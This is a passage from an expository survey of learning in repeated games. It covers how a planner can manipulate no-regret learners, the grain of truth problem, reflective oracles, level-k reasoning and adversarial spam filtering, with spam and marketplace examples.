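Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build such a learner from ordinary no-regret algorithms. The learner runs one copy of the algorithm for each of its actions, and each copy weights every round by the probability with which the learner played that action. As Hartline explains, this defeats the planner's scheme. When the learner moves to Right after round 550, the copy for Right has almost no history, so it quickly learns that Mid earns 1 per round while Right earns nothing, and the learner switches to Mid. The planner then loses 2 per round until it stops playing Bottom.

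This protection can take a long time to become effective. In another of Hartline's examples, the planner earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. When the planner plays Up, the learner earns slightly more from Right than from Left, say by 0.01, so the Stackelberg value is 0. A learner whose average swap regret has fallen to 0.005 might still play Left half the time, which gives the planner 0.5 per round. A learner that is nearly indifferent between two actions has little reason to learn which is better, even if its choice matters a great deal to the planner.

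Low swap regret is both sufficient and necessary to stop a planner from beating its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learning algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which a planner can do this. Ordinary swap regret is no longer the right measure in games where players have private information or make several moves in sequence. For those games, *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines a version that is both necessary and sufficient, and gives an efficient algorithm that keeps it low.

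### When both sides gain from manipulation

A planner can gain without making the learner worse off. In the game above, the learner earns nothing whether the planner follows the two-phase plan or commits to an even mix of Top and Bottom.

Two small changes to the payoffs make the plan good for both sides. The learner receives an extra 1 whenever the planner plays Bottom, whatever the learner does, and the planner earns 0.1 instead of 0 when it plays Top and the learner plays Left. The extra 1 raises all three of the learner's scores equally, so the learner behaves as before.

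| | Planner's average payoff | Learner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner commits to its best mix (always Top)** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Planner plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500** | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A learner with no swap regret would limit the planner to 0.1 and earn about 0.1 itself, a fifth of what it gets by being manipulable. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites a proof that a learner can also benefit from being manipulable in contracts, where one party designs payments to influence another's work.

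They therefore ask which learning algorithms are sensible for a learner that does not know the planner's aims. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other does at least as well against every possible planner and clearly better against some. Every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal. Multiplicative weights is not in some games, so a learner using it there could switch to a better algorithm without doing worse against any planner. But infinitely many other algorithms are also Pareto-optimal, and some of them allow outcomes like the one in the table.

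A learner with a good guess about the planner's aims could use this freedom. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest starting with the outcomes that a no-swap-regret algorithm allows and adding others that would benefit the learner. A lender is more likely than a spam filter to find such outcomes.

### When the planner does not know the learner's payoffs

In these results, the planner knows the learner's payoff from every outcome, but a real platform usually does not. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) examines whether a planner can learn these payoffs during the game and still obtain its Stackelberg value.

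They prove that a planner cannot guarantee itself its Stackelberg value if it knows only that the learner has no regret. Their proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the planner uses, some no-regret learner can keep it from finding out which game it is in. In one of the two games, the planner then falls short of its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. The learner can hide the game and still have no regret because the no-regret guarantee allows some mistakes, as long as they are rare enough in the long run.

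The planner can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. Suppose that a spammer with two hiding places always shifts towards the one that would have done better against the filter's latest mix. In the fraud game, the platform needs to find the point at which the spammer switches from text to links, which is at two-thirds. It could search for it like this:

1. The platform inspects text half the time. The spammer shifts towards the text, so the switching point is above 1/2.
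2. The platform inspects text three-quarters of the time. The spammer shifts towards the links, so the point is between 1/2 and 3/4.
3. The platform keeps halving the interval. After ten tests, it knows the point to within about 0.001.

The platform then commits to a mix slightly above the switching point. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of search works when both sides have two actions. For learners with more actions, they give another method, in which the planner tries each of its own actions many times and works out the learner's payoffs from how the learner's probabilities change. This method tolerates some noise in the updates, but the planner must know the learner's step sizes and the formula that turns payoffs into new probabilities.

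Both methods aim only for the Stackelberg value. To exceed that value with a scheme like the one used against the mean-based learner, a planner would also need to predict when the learner will change actions. Private payoffs therefore give the learner some protection, but less if it uses a well-known algorithm with standard settings.

### One marketplace owner and several sellers

Platforms usually face many learners at once, and then they may not be able to get even the Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners who each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two pairs of actions. The planner has only one action, so it cannot influence them. It earns 1 if they coordinate on the first pair and 0 if they coordinate on the second, and they may stay on the second with no regret. In another example, the learners cycle through three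 combinations of actions and the planner loses 1/3 per round, although it would get 0 in any Nash equilibrium between the learners.

Learners also have a weaker defence against manipulation when there are several of them. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider a marketplace owner and several sellers who set prices with learning algorithms. The owner can collect data on all the sellers, but the sellers may not know exactly how the owner makes its profits. The sellers' algorithms are *jointly non-manipulable* if the owner can do no better by varying its behaviour over time than by using one fixed mix of actions.

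Sellers can fail to achieve this even if each has no swap regret. In Collina and colleagues' example, the owner and two sellers each choose 0 or 1 each round. A seller earns 1 by matching the owner, and the owner earns 1 when the two sellers choose differently. Both sellers use Blum and Mansour's algorithm with the same settings, so they always have the same probability of choosing 1, but they make separate random draws. The owner does best when that probability is one half, because the sellers then differ half the time.

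If the owner alternates between 0 and 1, neither option gets ahead, so the sellers' probabilities stay almost even and the owner earns nearly 0.5 per round. If the owner tosses a fair coin instead, one option gets ahead by chance, both sellers lean towards it, and they make the same choice more often. By the paper's formulas, the owner then earns roughly 0.485 per round. A biased coin would make the sellers lean even further. The gain from alternating is small, but Collina and colleagues prove that it does not disappear as the game gets longer.

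Each seller's guarantee covers only its own choices. The owner profits from how often the two sellers agree, which neither guarantee covers, and it can influence this because both sellers react to the same history.

If the sellers shared secret random numbers, they could avoid the problem by acting as a single learner with no swap regret. But competitors may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues give a defence that needs no shared randomness. It is meant to produce outcomes in which the owner uses a fixed mix and the sellers respond with a Nash equilibrium among themselves, or averages of such outcomes.

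In each round, every seller uses the public record of the owner's actions to compute how far play has strayed from these target outcomes. It then finds a Nash equilibrium of an imaginary game in which the sellers have their real payoffs and the owner wants to increase the discrepancy. All the sellers compute the same equilibrium, and each plays its own part. After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of the target outcomes, or 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. With one more adjustment, an owner can reach any of these outcomes by playing a fixed mix or choosing among fixed mixes, so it gains nothing from more complicated plans. Each seller also has no swap regret.

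For this, the sellers need to know one another's payoffs, but not the owner's, and all of them have to use the agreed algorithm. Collina and colleagues add a safeguard in case one seller abandons it. Each of the others compares its earnings with what it should be earning, and permanently switches to Blum and Mansour's algorithm if the difference is too large. After switching, a seller still has no swap regret, but the sellers lose their joint protection against the owner.

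Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round is hard, because no known algorithm can do it quickly in all large games. Collina and colleagues prove that a general defence cannot avoid this difficulty. They construct a game in which the owner can earn whatever a seller would have gained by switching to another action. The sellers can keep the owner's earnings at zero only if neither would gain by switching, which means they are playing a Nash equilibrium. An efficient defence for every game would therefore make it possible to find Nash equilibria efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Sellers in markets with a simple structure may not need a general defence. In single-item auctions, for example, researchers have found efficient algorithms that protect several bidders at once.

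## Whether two rational opponents can learn to predict each other

A planner can forecast a learner that follows a fixed rule, but if both sides plan, neither follows a fixed rule that the other could forecast. In the spam game, each side can work through the cycle of best responses before it moves. Each side's forecast depends on the other side's forecast of it, and this reasoning has no natural stopping point.

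The economist Ken Binmore made the regress precise by treating each player as a procedure that reads a description of the opponent's procedure and picks an action. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains that in matching pennies no such procedure can choose a best response to every opponent. If both players had one and could not randomise, their actions would be best responses to each other, and matching pennies has no such pair of actions. Randomising does not solve the problem. But players who meet repeatedly can learn from the opponent's actions as well as reason about them.

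### Beliefs with a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which this learning succeeds. In its model, the players repeat a game forever. Each player starts with a belief that assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using, and updates it by Bayes's rule after every round. Each knows its own payoffs and chooses a strategy that maximises its expected payoff given its belief. If every belief contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, then the players' forecasts become accurate and their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

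An accurate forecast here means one with the right probabilities. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, the best possible forecast is 50%.

Even a very small grain of truth is enough. Suppose the spammer's actual strategy involves no randomising, and the filter's belief gives that strategy a probability of 1/1,000. The belief must then give a probability of at least 1/1,000 to the spammer's actual sequence of hiding places. Each time the filter gives the actual hiding place a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. Ten halvings would bring it to 1/1,024, below the minimum, so the filter can do this at most nine times. With a grain of one in a million, the limit is 19.

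Kalai and Lehrer's theorem holds under the slightly weaker condition that a player's belief doesn't rule out anything that has a positive probability of happening. The players may remain wrong about how the opponent would have reacted to moves that nobody made.

The condition is still demanding, because a strategy specifies how the opponent will react to everything it might see during the game. Nachbar shows that a player cannot allow for every possible strategy. For any method of forecasting, there is an opponent who always does whatever the method considers less likely. If the filter gives the text a 30% chance and the links 70%, this spammer is certain to use the text. The forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points every time, so every belief leaves out some strategies that would defeat it.

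Some small families of strategies do work. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities the player gives to the different rounds, the best response is a strategy of the same kind. Both beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, and the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If the players also consider it possible that the opponent copies their last move, the best response is no longer in the family.

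The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large family of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that family.

### Families that leave out their own best responses

Nachbar illustrates the difficulty with matching pennies, in which player A wins if the coins match and player B wins if they differ. Each player believes the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin every round, and gives each possibility some probability. Each could learn to predict any of these strategies, but none of them is a best response to such a belief. A player who sees the opponent show heads in the first round should play the best reply to heads from then on, but all three strategies ignore the opponent's moves.

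Suppose both players consider heads more likely at first. A therefore shows heads and B shows tails. A has now seen B show tails, so A shows tails from then on. B also keeps showing tails after seeing A's heads, to differ from a player who might always show heads. The coins match in every round after the first, and B loses all of those rounds.

B has seen one head followed by a run of tails, which rules out both "always heads" and "always tails". The only explanation B still considers is a fair coin, against which all of B's options are equally good, so B has no reason to change. B can lose a thousand rounds in a row and still believe it has even odds in the next one, because B's beliefs don't include A's strategy.

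Adding that strategy to the family does not solve the problem, because the best response then becomes more complicated as well. Nachbar proves this for every family that meets a set of conditions he calls *neutrality*. They require that the family:

- does not depend on the payoffs;
- treats players and actions symmetrically;
- includes trivial variants of its members, such as a strategy with two actions swapped;
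- does not shrink when a player has more actions to choose from;
- includes, for every strategy that randomises, one that does not and that only takes actions the first might take.

Strategies that remember only the last ten rounds form a neutral family, and so do strategies that a finite computer program can carry out.

The proof starts with any non-random strategy in the family. In matching pennies, some opposing strategy beats it in every round by computing its next move and countering it. That opposing strategy is a trivial variant of the original, so a neutral family contains it too. If the player's belief let the player learn to predict every strategy in the family, the player would foresee these losses and not choose the original strategy, so the original is not a best response. Randomising does not help, because if a randomising strategy is optimal, so is every non-random strategy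 it mixes over.

In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, this holds however patient the players are. In other games where no action is always at least as good as the rest, it holds if the players care little enough about the future. In the published 1997 version, Nachbar states that players who optimise given beliefs of this kind each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result to a more general kind of diversity in beliefs.

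Players who begin in equilibrium can still optimise and predict each other. But their beliefs must be compatible from the start, and repeated play was supposed to explain how players come to have such beliefs.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong. To reach equilibrium, players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the family. Under this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, in which players benefit from making compatible choices. A spammer and a filter are not playing a coordination game, because one of them always wants to avoid the other's choice.

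### Private payoffs

Nachbar's result leaves room for players with unusual beliefs. Foster and Young place no restrictions on beliefs or learning methods, but assume each player's payoffs are private. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

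Assume first that the players care only about the next round. The argument then goes as follows:

1. After ten rounds, B appears to be alternating between heads and tails, so A expects tails and is certain to show tails. If B is also good at predicting, B expects this and shows heads, and A's prediction was wrong.
2. The same problem arises whenever both players are certain of their next moves. One of them is about to lose and, with a good forecast, would have chosen differently. So if both forecasts are good, at least one player must be about to randomise, and the other must know it.
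3. A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. If there is any difference at all, the player always takes the better one.
4. A player's forecast depends on its initial beliefs and the moves so far. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so the player can have only finitely many different forecasts.
5. Each forecast makes the player indifferent only if its tastes satisfy an exact equation. If tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy one of these equations is zero.

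With probability 1, then, neither player is ever exactly indifferent, and in every round at least one of them makes a bad prediction.

The same argument applies to the spam game. Suppose spam that gets through is worth v to the spammer if it is in the text and w if it is in the links, and let p be the spammer's forecast of the probability that the filter inspects the text. The spammer is indifferent between the two only if v(1 − p) = wp, so p = v/(v + w). With the original values of 4 and 2, p is 2/3.

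Suppose that v is really 4.1. The spammer is then indifferent between text and links only if it expects the filter to inspect the text with probability 4.1/6.1, or about 0.672. If it forecasts 2/3 instead, it expects to earn 1.367 from the text and 1.333 from the links, so it puts all its spam in the text. A filter that predicts this will inspect the text every time, so the spammer's forecast is too low by 1/3.

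More data might bring the spammer's forecast closer to 0.672, but the spammer is indifferent only if the forecast equals v/(v + w) exactly. After ten messages there are 4^10 possible histories, or about a million, and the spammer has at most one forecast for each. A value of v/(v + w) drawn from a continuous range has no chance of matching any of these forecasts. This remains true however long the game lasts, because all the finite histories can still be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the platform's losses are also private, the platform has no chance of being indifferent either.

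Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who care about the future. It has these conditions:

- The game has two players and finitely many actions. It starts out zero-sum, and all of its equilibria use every action.
- Before the first round, a small random amount shifts each payoff. The shifts are independent draws from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2. Both players know this distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs.
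- After every history, each player follows the strategy that is best given its forecasts. Players may be patient or impatient, as long as they give later rounds less weight than earlier ones.
- Players learn only from the moves they observe.

If λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles close to equilibrium. The spam game meets these conditions once each of its payoffs has a small private shift.

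Foster and Young measure a player's error as the squared distance between the probabilities it forecast for the opponent's next move and the probabilities the opponent actually used. A player learns to predict if the average of these errors goes to zero as the game continues, so it can still make bad forecasts as long as they become rare.

Patient players make the proof harder because they might accept a loss now for later gains, and might do so predictably. Suppose both players forecast well over a long stretch. Neither can expect to gain much, because the game is nearly zero-sum and each can secure an average payoff of about zero by tossing a coin. If one player were nearly certain to show heads, the other could win that round and toss a coin from then on, which would earn more than it could otherwise expect. Both players must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires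 their payoffs to satisfy an exact equation.

### Individuals and averages

The theorem concerns forecasts of an opponent's next move. Long-run frequencies can be much easier to predict, as in fictitious play. Suppose that a filter always forecasts a one-third chance that the spam is in the text, and that in the long run it is there in a third of the rounds. The forecast matches the average, but if the spammer already knows where it will hide the spam each time, the forecast is off by two-thirds in a third of the rounds and by one-third in the rest. The average squared error therefore stays at 2/9. An observer who cares only about total volumes might be satisfied with that forecast, but the filter could catch far more spam with a better one.

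Large populations can be predictable in another way. Suppose many spammers value spam in the links at 2 and spam in the text at amounts spread evenly between 3.5 and 4.5. If the filter inspects the text about 67.6% of the time, spammers who value the text above about 4.17 will use it and the rest will use the links. About a third of the spam will then be in the text, although no individual randomises. With 1,000 spammers drawn at random, the share in the text will be within three percentage points of one-third about 95% of the time.

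A filter that can't tell the spammers apart therefore forecasts well if it gives each message a one-third chance of having its spam in the text. For a spammer the filter can recognise, the correct probability is always 0 or 1. Foster and Young note that Nash suggested reading an equilibrium as a description of average behaviour, and that John Harsanyi developed a model of this kind in 1973.

Foster and Young make a related point about a player with what they consider the best possible beliefs, which give the right probability to each type of opponent, given the history so far. The player's forecasts are correct when averaged over the types that could have produced that history, but for almost every actual opponent, they are not close to correct.

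The averages in the spam example also depend on the spammers differing from one another. If they all use the same software, or all learn on the same morning that the filter has stopped checking links, they will change tactics together, and the platform will face something much more like a single opponent.

### How much depends on exact indifference and private payoffs

The argument from private payoffs holds only if players respond to even the smallest difference in payoff. In the example where v is 4.1, a spammer who expects the filter to inspect the text two-thirds of the time earns 1.367 by always using the text. If the spammer uses the text a third of the time, it earns 1.344, less than 2% below the maximum. A filter with the original losses of 4 and 2 is then indifferent and can keep inspecting the text two-thirds of the time. If it does, both forecasts are correct. Spammers who ignore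 a difference of 2% could therefore be predictable, although they would have no reason to choose one-third over any other mix.

*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who are almost rational in this sense. They form hypotheses about their opponents' strategies, often test them against recent moves, and replace any that fail. Their strategies are always close to best responses to their beliefs.

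Nachbar's result is less sensitive to small departures from perfect rationality. It still holds if players occasionally take an action by mistake. For impatient players whose strategies are computer programs, it holds even if the programs can use randomness and need only be close to optimal at every stage.

Players who know all the payoffs can work out the game's equilibria, but Nachbar's players can still fail to predict each other because they cannot infer an opponent's beliefs from payoffs alone. To forecast well, players also need a reason to expect equilibrium play.

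Prediction can also be possible when payoffs are private. Kalai and Lehrer show that players eventually play as if they knew one another's payoffs, provided they start in an equilibrium in which their strategies already allow for every set of payoffs the others might have. If the spammer's value for the text can only be 3, 4 or 5, a belief can give the true value a positive probability. But in a continuous range, every exact value has a probability of zero, and the grain of truth can disappear.

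### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found the first large family of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. They describe strategies as computer programs. A program could predict its opponent by running the opponent's program. But if the opponent does the same, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes.

To break the loop, both programs can consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs without running them. Given a program, an input and a probability p, the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. A *reflective* oracle also answers queries about programs that consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. If a program might never finish,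 the oracle can assign the probability of that happening to either output.

Such an oracle avoids contradictions by randomising. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 if the answer were yes and always output 1 if it were no. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to randomise.

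The same mechanism produces the mixed equilibrium of the spam game. Let p again be the probability that the filter inspects the text. To choose between the text and the links, the spammer builds a program that outputs 1 with probability 1 − 0.75p, which is above 1/2 if the text is the better choice and below 1/2 if the links are. The spammer asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and follows the answer. The filter chooses in the same way.

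If p were above 2/3, the oracle would always send the spammer to the links, and would then have to send the filter there too, making p zero. If p were below 2/3, it would send both to the text, making p equal to 1. Only p = 2/3 is consistent. By the same reasoning, the spammer uses the text exactly one-third of the time. The randomness comes entirely from the oracle's answers to exactly balanced questions, and neither player prefers to randomise.

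In this example, each program knows how the other works. To model learning, Leike and colleagues consider all the strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, which include every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out. These strategies can be listed one by one, so a player can give each a positive probability. A program with the oracle can compute forecasts from this belief and a best response to those forecasts. The best response is therefore on the list, so when both players hold such beliefs and play best responses, each gives the other's actual strategy a positive probability, which is what it means for their beliefs to contain a grain of truth.

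*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller proof for the setting that Kalai and Lehrer studied, in which players know the rules and their own payoffs. The earlier paper asserted this result without constructing the right family of strategies. It also said that players must know their opponents are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the next round come close to showing heads and tails with equal probability, although their decision rule doesn't require them to randomise.

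When the players do not know what game they are in, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which A keeps repeating heads, heads, tails while B always shows heads. B wins only a third of the time, though it could win every round by countering A's pattern. But B initially thinks it highly probable that any departure from "always heads" will end all future rewards, so it never tries anything else and never finds out that this belief is wrong. A spammer might similarly keep using a poor method for fear that a change would get its account blocked.

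*Thompson sampling* avoids this problem by making the player explore enough to correct mistaken beliefs. The player draws one possible environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as though it were the real one. It then updates its beliefs and draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that, in any game that a program can simulate, if all players use this method, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response approaches 1.

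*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies reflective oracles, and a new variant of them, to agents that predict their own future behaviour as well as their environment.

### Why the oracle escapes the impossibility results

Nachbar's proof requires the family to include a non-random counterpart for every strategy that randomises. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle's family does not meet this condition. They number all the programs and construct a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for program t's more likely action and then does the opposite. Every non-random strategy in the family has a number, and the constructed strategy is certain to act differently from it in the round with that number, so none of them can be the constructed strategy's counterpart. If a random strategy is optimal, the non-random strategies it mixes over are optimal too, but they may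 lie outside the family, so the contradiction does not follow.

Foster and Young's argument does not apply because it needs payoffs drawn from a continuous range, and the oracle's family covers only payoffs that a program can compute to any desired accuracy. All such payoffs fit on a numbered list, so a draw from a continuous range misses them all with probability 1. The two theorems therefore do not conflict. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs through how it assigns the missing probability of programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues explain that this influence is enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

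In practice, replacing the oracle seems to be a much bigger obstacle than the restriction to computable payoffs. A spammer that counts its profits in cents meets that restriction.

### What limit-computability allows

No program can act as a reflective oracle and be sure to answer correctly in a finite time. But Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that approach the right answer to each query.

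At stage k, the procedure proposes answers to the first k queries, as probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those queries for k steps to look for contradictions. If the answers pass, it moves on to the next stage. If no consistent extension exists, it goes back and changes earlier answers. It returns to any given stage only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles.

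However, there is no general way to tell whether an answer has settled. Leike and colleagues compare the procedure to an *anytime algorithm*, which a user can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. A filter that has to sort a message within a second could use such an answer, but with no guarantee about how wrong it might be. A longer run would eventually help, but nobody could say in advance how long is enough. The theorem shows that mutual prediction is consistent in principle, but it does not give a platform a method with a known running time or error.

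Both players must also use the same oracle. More than one reflective oracle exists, and when a game has several equilibria, the oracle's answers determine which one the players expect. Sharing an oracle is a strong form of the coordination before play that Nachbar's result requires. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption of a shared oracle for separate players. They speculate that it might suit partly cooperative groups, such as members of a common culture. A spam filter and a spammer would have no reason to cooperate in choosing an oracle.

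Wyeth and colleagues also note that people have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to end somewhere. A shared oracle is one model of how it ends, and a player who stops after a step or two is another.

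## Reasoning a few steps ahead

*Level-k reasoning* describes players who think about their opponents only to a fixed depth. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and chooses at random or takes the obvious option. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Each player above level 0 assumes that everyone else reasons one step less, so two of them at the same level are both wrong about each other.

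### The guessing game

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, studied this kind of reasoning with a game that is now the standard test. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, usually two-thirds, wins. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50. A level-1 player therefore picks 33.3, a level-2 player picks 22.2, and deeper reasoning leads towards 0, the only equilibrium. In experiments, few people choose 0 at first.

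The *cognitive hierarchy* model makes players a little more realistic. A level-3 player, for example, expects a mixture of opponents at levels 0, 1 and 2. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) describes the version with the most empirical support, in which the levels follow a Poisson distribution. If the average depth is 1.5 steps, the two models predict these guesses:

| Level | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy |
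|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

In such a cognitive hierarchy, the average guess is 33.5 and the winning number is about 22, so someone who picks the equilibrium number of 0 will probably lose.

A high guess can mean that a player hasn't worked out the game, or that the player has but doubts that others will. The two-player version separates these explanations. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the smaller one, so 0 can't lose, whatever the opponent does, and doubts about the opponent can't explain a higher guess. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), only 6 of 72 subjects chose 0 in both of their two-player contests.

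Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game that makes it easier to infer a player's depth of reasoning from a single choice. Two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one shekel less than the other. A level 0 player asks for 20, a level 1 player for 19, a level 2 player for 18, and so on. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), Arad and Rubinstein concluded that a mixture of levels 0 to 3, plus some random choices, best explained how people played.

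### When the steps form a cycle

In the guessing game, each extra step brings a player closer to equilibrium. In the spam game, the steps lead back to where they started. Suppose that a level-0 filter inspects text:

| Level | Player | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | filter | inspects text |
| 1 | spammer | uses links |
| 2 | filter | inspects links |
| 3 | spammer | uses text |
| 4 | filter | inspects text |

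Against the level-0 filter, a level-1 spammer earns 2 per message. A level-3 spammer reasons more deeply but puts all its spam in the text, where that filter catches it. It does well only against a level-2 filter, from which it earns 4. Extra depth therefore helps a side that is exactly one step ahead. A level-5 spammer also beats the level-0 filter, but only because it makes the same choice as a level-1 spammer. However deeply the filter reasons, it never arrives at the equilibrium strategy of inspecting text two-thirds of the time.

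*K-Level Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar effect in language models that simulate their opponents. Reasoning one level above the opponent helped, but reasoning two levels above could lower the win rate. In the simulations in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017), learners who tried to pre-empt each other's next move behaved much like learners who didn't, and adding more levels of anticipation made no substantial difference.

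### A spam filter that anticipates disguises

Dalvi and colleagues built what amounts to a level-2 spam filter. Their level-0 filter is naive Bayes, a standard method that scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if the total score of its words is too high.

The level-1 spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the score down to the threshold. Suppose a message scores 5 points too high, and the spammer can add three innocent words that lower the score by 3, 2 and 1 points, at a cost of 1 each. The first two words are enough. The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than getting the message through is worth. Finding the cheapest changes is NP-hard in general, but rounding the scores allows a fast solution.

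For each incoming message, the level-2 filter finds the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one, and adds up their probabilities. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a certain message containing the word "linguistics" makes up 6 in a million legitimate messages and 1 in a million undisguised spam messages. An ordinary filter gives it a one in seven chance of being spam. But suppose the same message without that word makes up 20 in a million undisguised spam messages, and adding the word is the spammer's easiest way to disguise it. After disguise, the version with the word makes up 21 in a million spam messages, so the chance that it is spam is 21/27, or 78%.

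Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer gained 20 from each spam message that got through. It paid 1 for each word it added or replaced, or 0.1 per character in a version where longer words cost more. With blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing spam, the filters made these errors:

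| Disguise | Ordinary filter: spam missed | Ordinary filter: legitimate mail blocked | Level-2 filter: spam missed | Level-2 filter: legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

When the spammer could add words, every spam message got past the ordinary filter, while the level-2 filter did about as well as if there had been no attack. The level-2 filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. A spammer would usually have disguised a message that looks like spam, so the filter treats one that still looks like spam as probably legitimate.

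But a level-3 spammer could exploit that inference by sending its original messages undisguised. The level-2 filter assigns zero probability of spam to any undisguised message that a spammer would have found worth disguising, so these messages would get through. The experiment didn't test this, since its spammer always did what the filter's model predicted and each side knew the other's payoffs. Dalvi and colleagues left the best strategy against an adversary-aware filter as an open problem.

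They did simulate repeated rounds with a less sophisticated spammer. In each round, the spammer fitted a naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and added the words that looked most innocent. The filter then adapted. It kept doing better than an ordinary filter, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. Once the spammer used a word heavily, the word stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped it until it looked innocent again.

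### Users who anticipate one another

*Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) brings level-k reasoning into strategic classification. A level-1 user responds to the model the platform has deployed, as most earlier work assumes users do. A level-2 user expects everyone else to respond this way, works out what model the platform would then learn, and responds to that model. For example, a level-2 job applicant might avoid a popular keyword because it will lose its value once everyone uses it.

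Retraining settles faster when people reason further ahead. Take the earlier example in which an outcome equals 1 plus half the prediction. If people respond to the current prediction, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75. If they are all at level 2, it gives 1.5, 1.875 and about 1.97, because each retraining has the same effect as two in the first case. Both sequences approach 2. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds more generally, for any mixture of levels from 1 upwards, under the same condition on sensitivity and curvature that Perdomo and colleagues used. The stable model is the same at every depth, so users gain nothing in the long run by reasoning further ahead than others.

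When that condition fails, deeper reasoning can make the model move away from the stable model faster. In the example where the outcome equals 1 minus 1.5 times the prediction, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by 1.5 if people are at level 1, and by 2.25 if they are at level 2.

Zhu and colleagues confirmed the faster convergence in simulations of a lender whose applicants were at levels 1 and 2. Their mixtures leave out level-0 users, who don't react at all. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) shows that under the standard model of strategic behaviour, a stable classifier may not exist if even a small random share of people don't respond. The bank where one in ten applicants never adjusted had no stable threshold, so its threshold cycled. The levels also describe only how users reason about other users, while the platform retrains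 without anticipating anyone's response.

### Learning that anticipates learning

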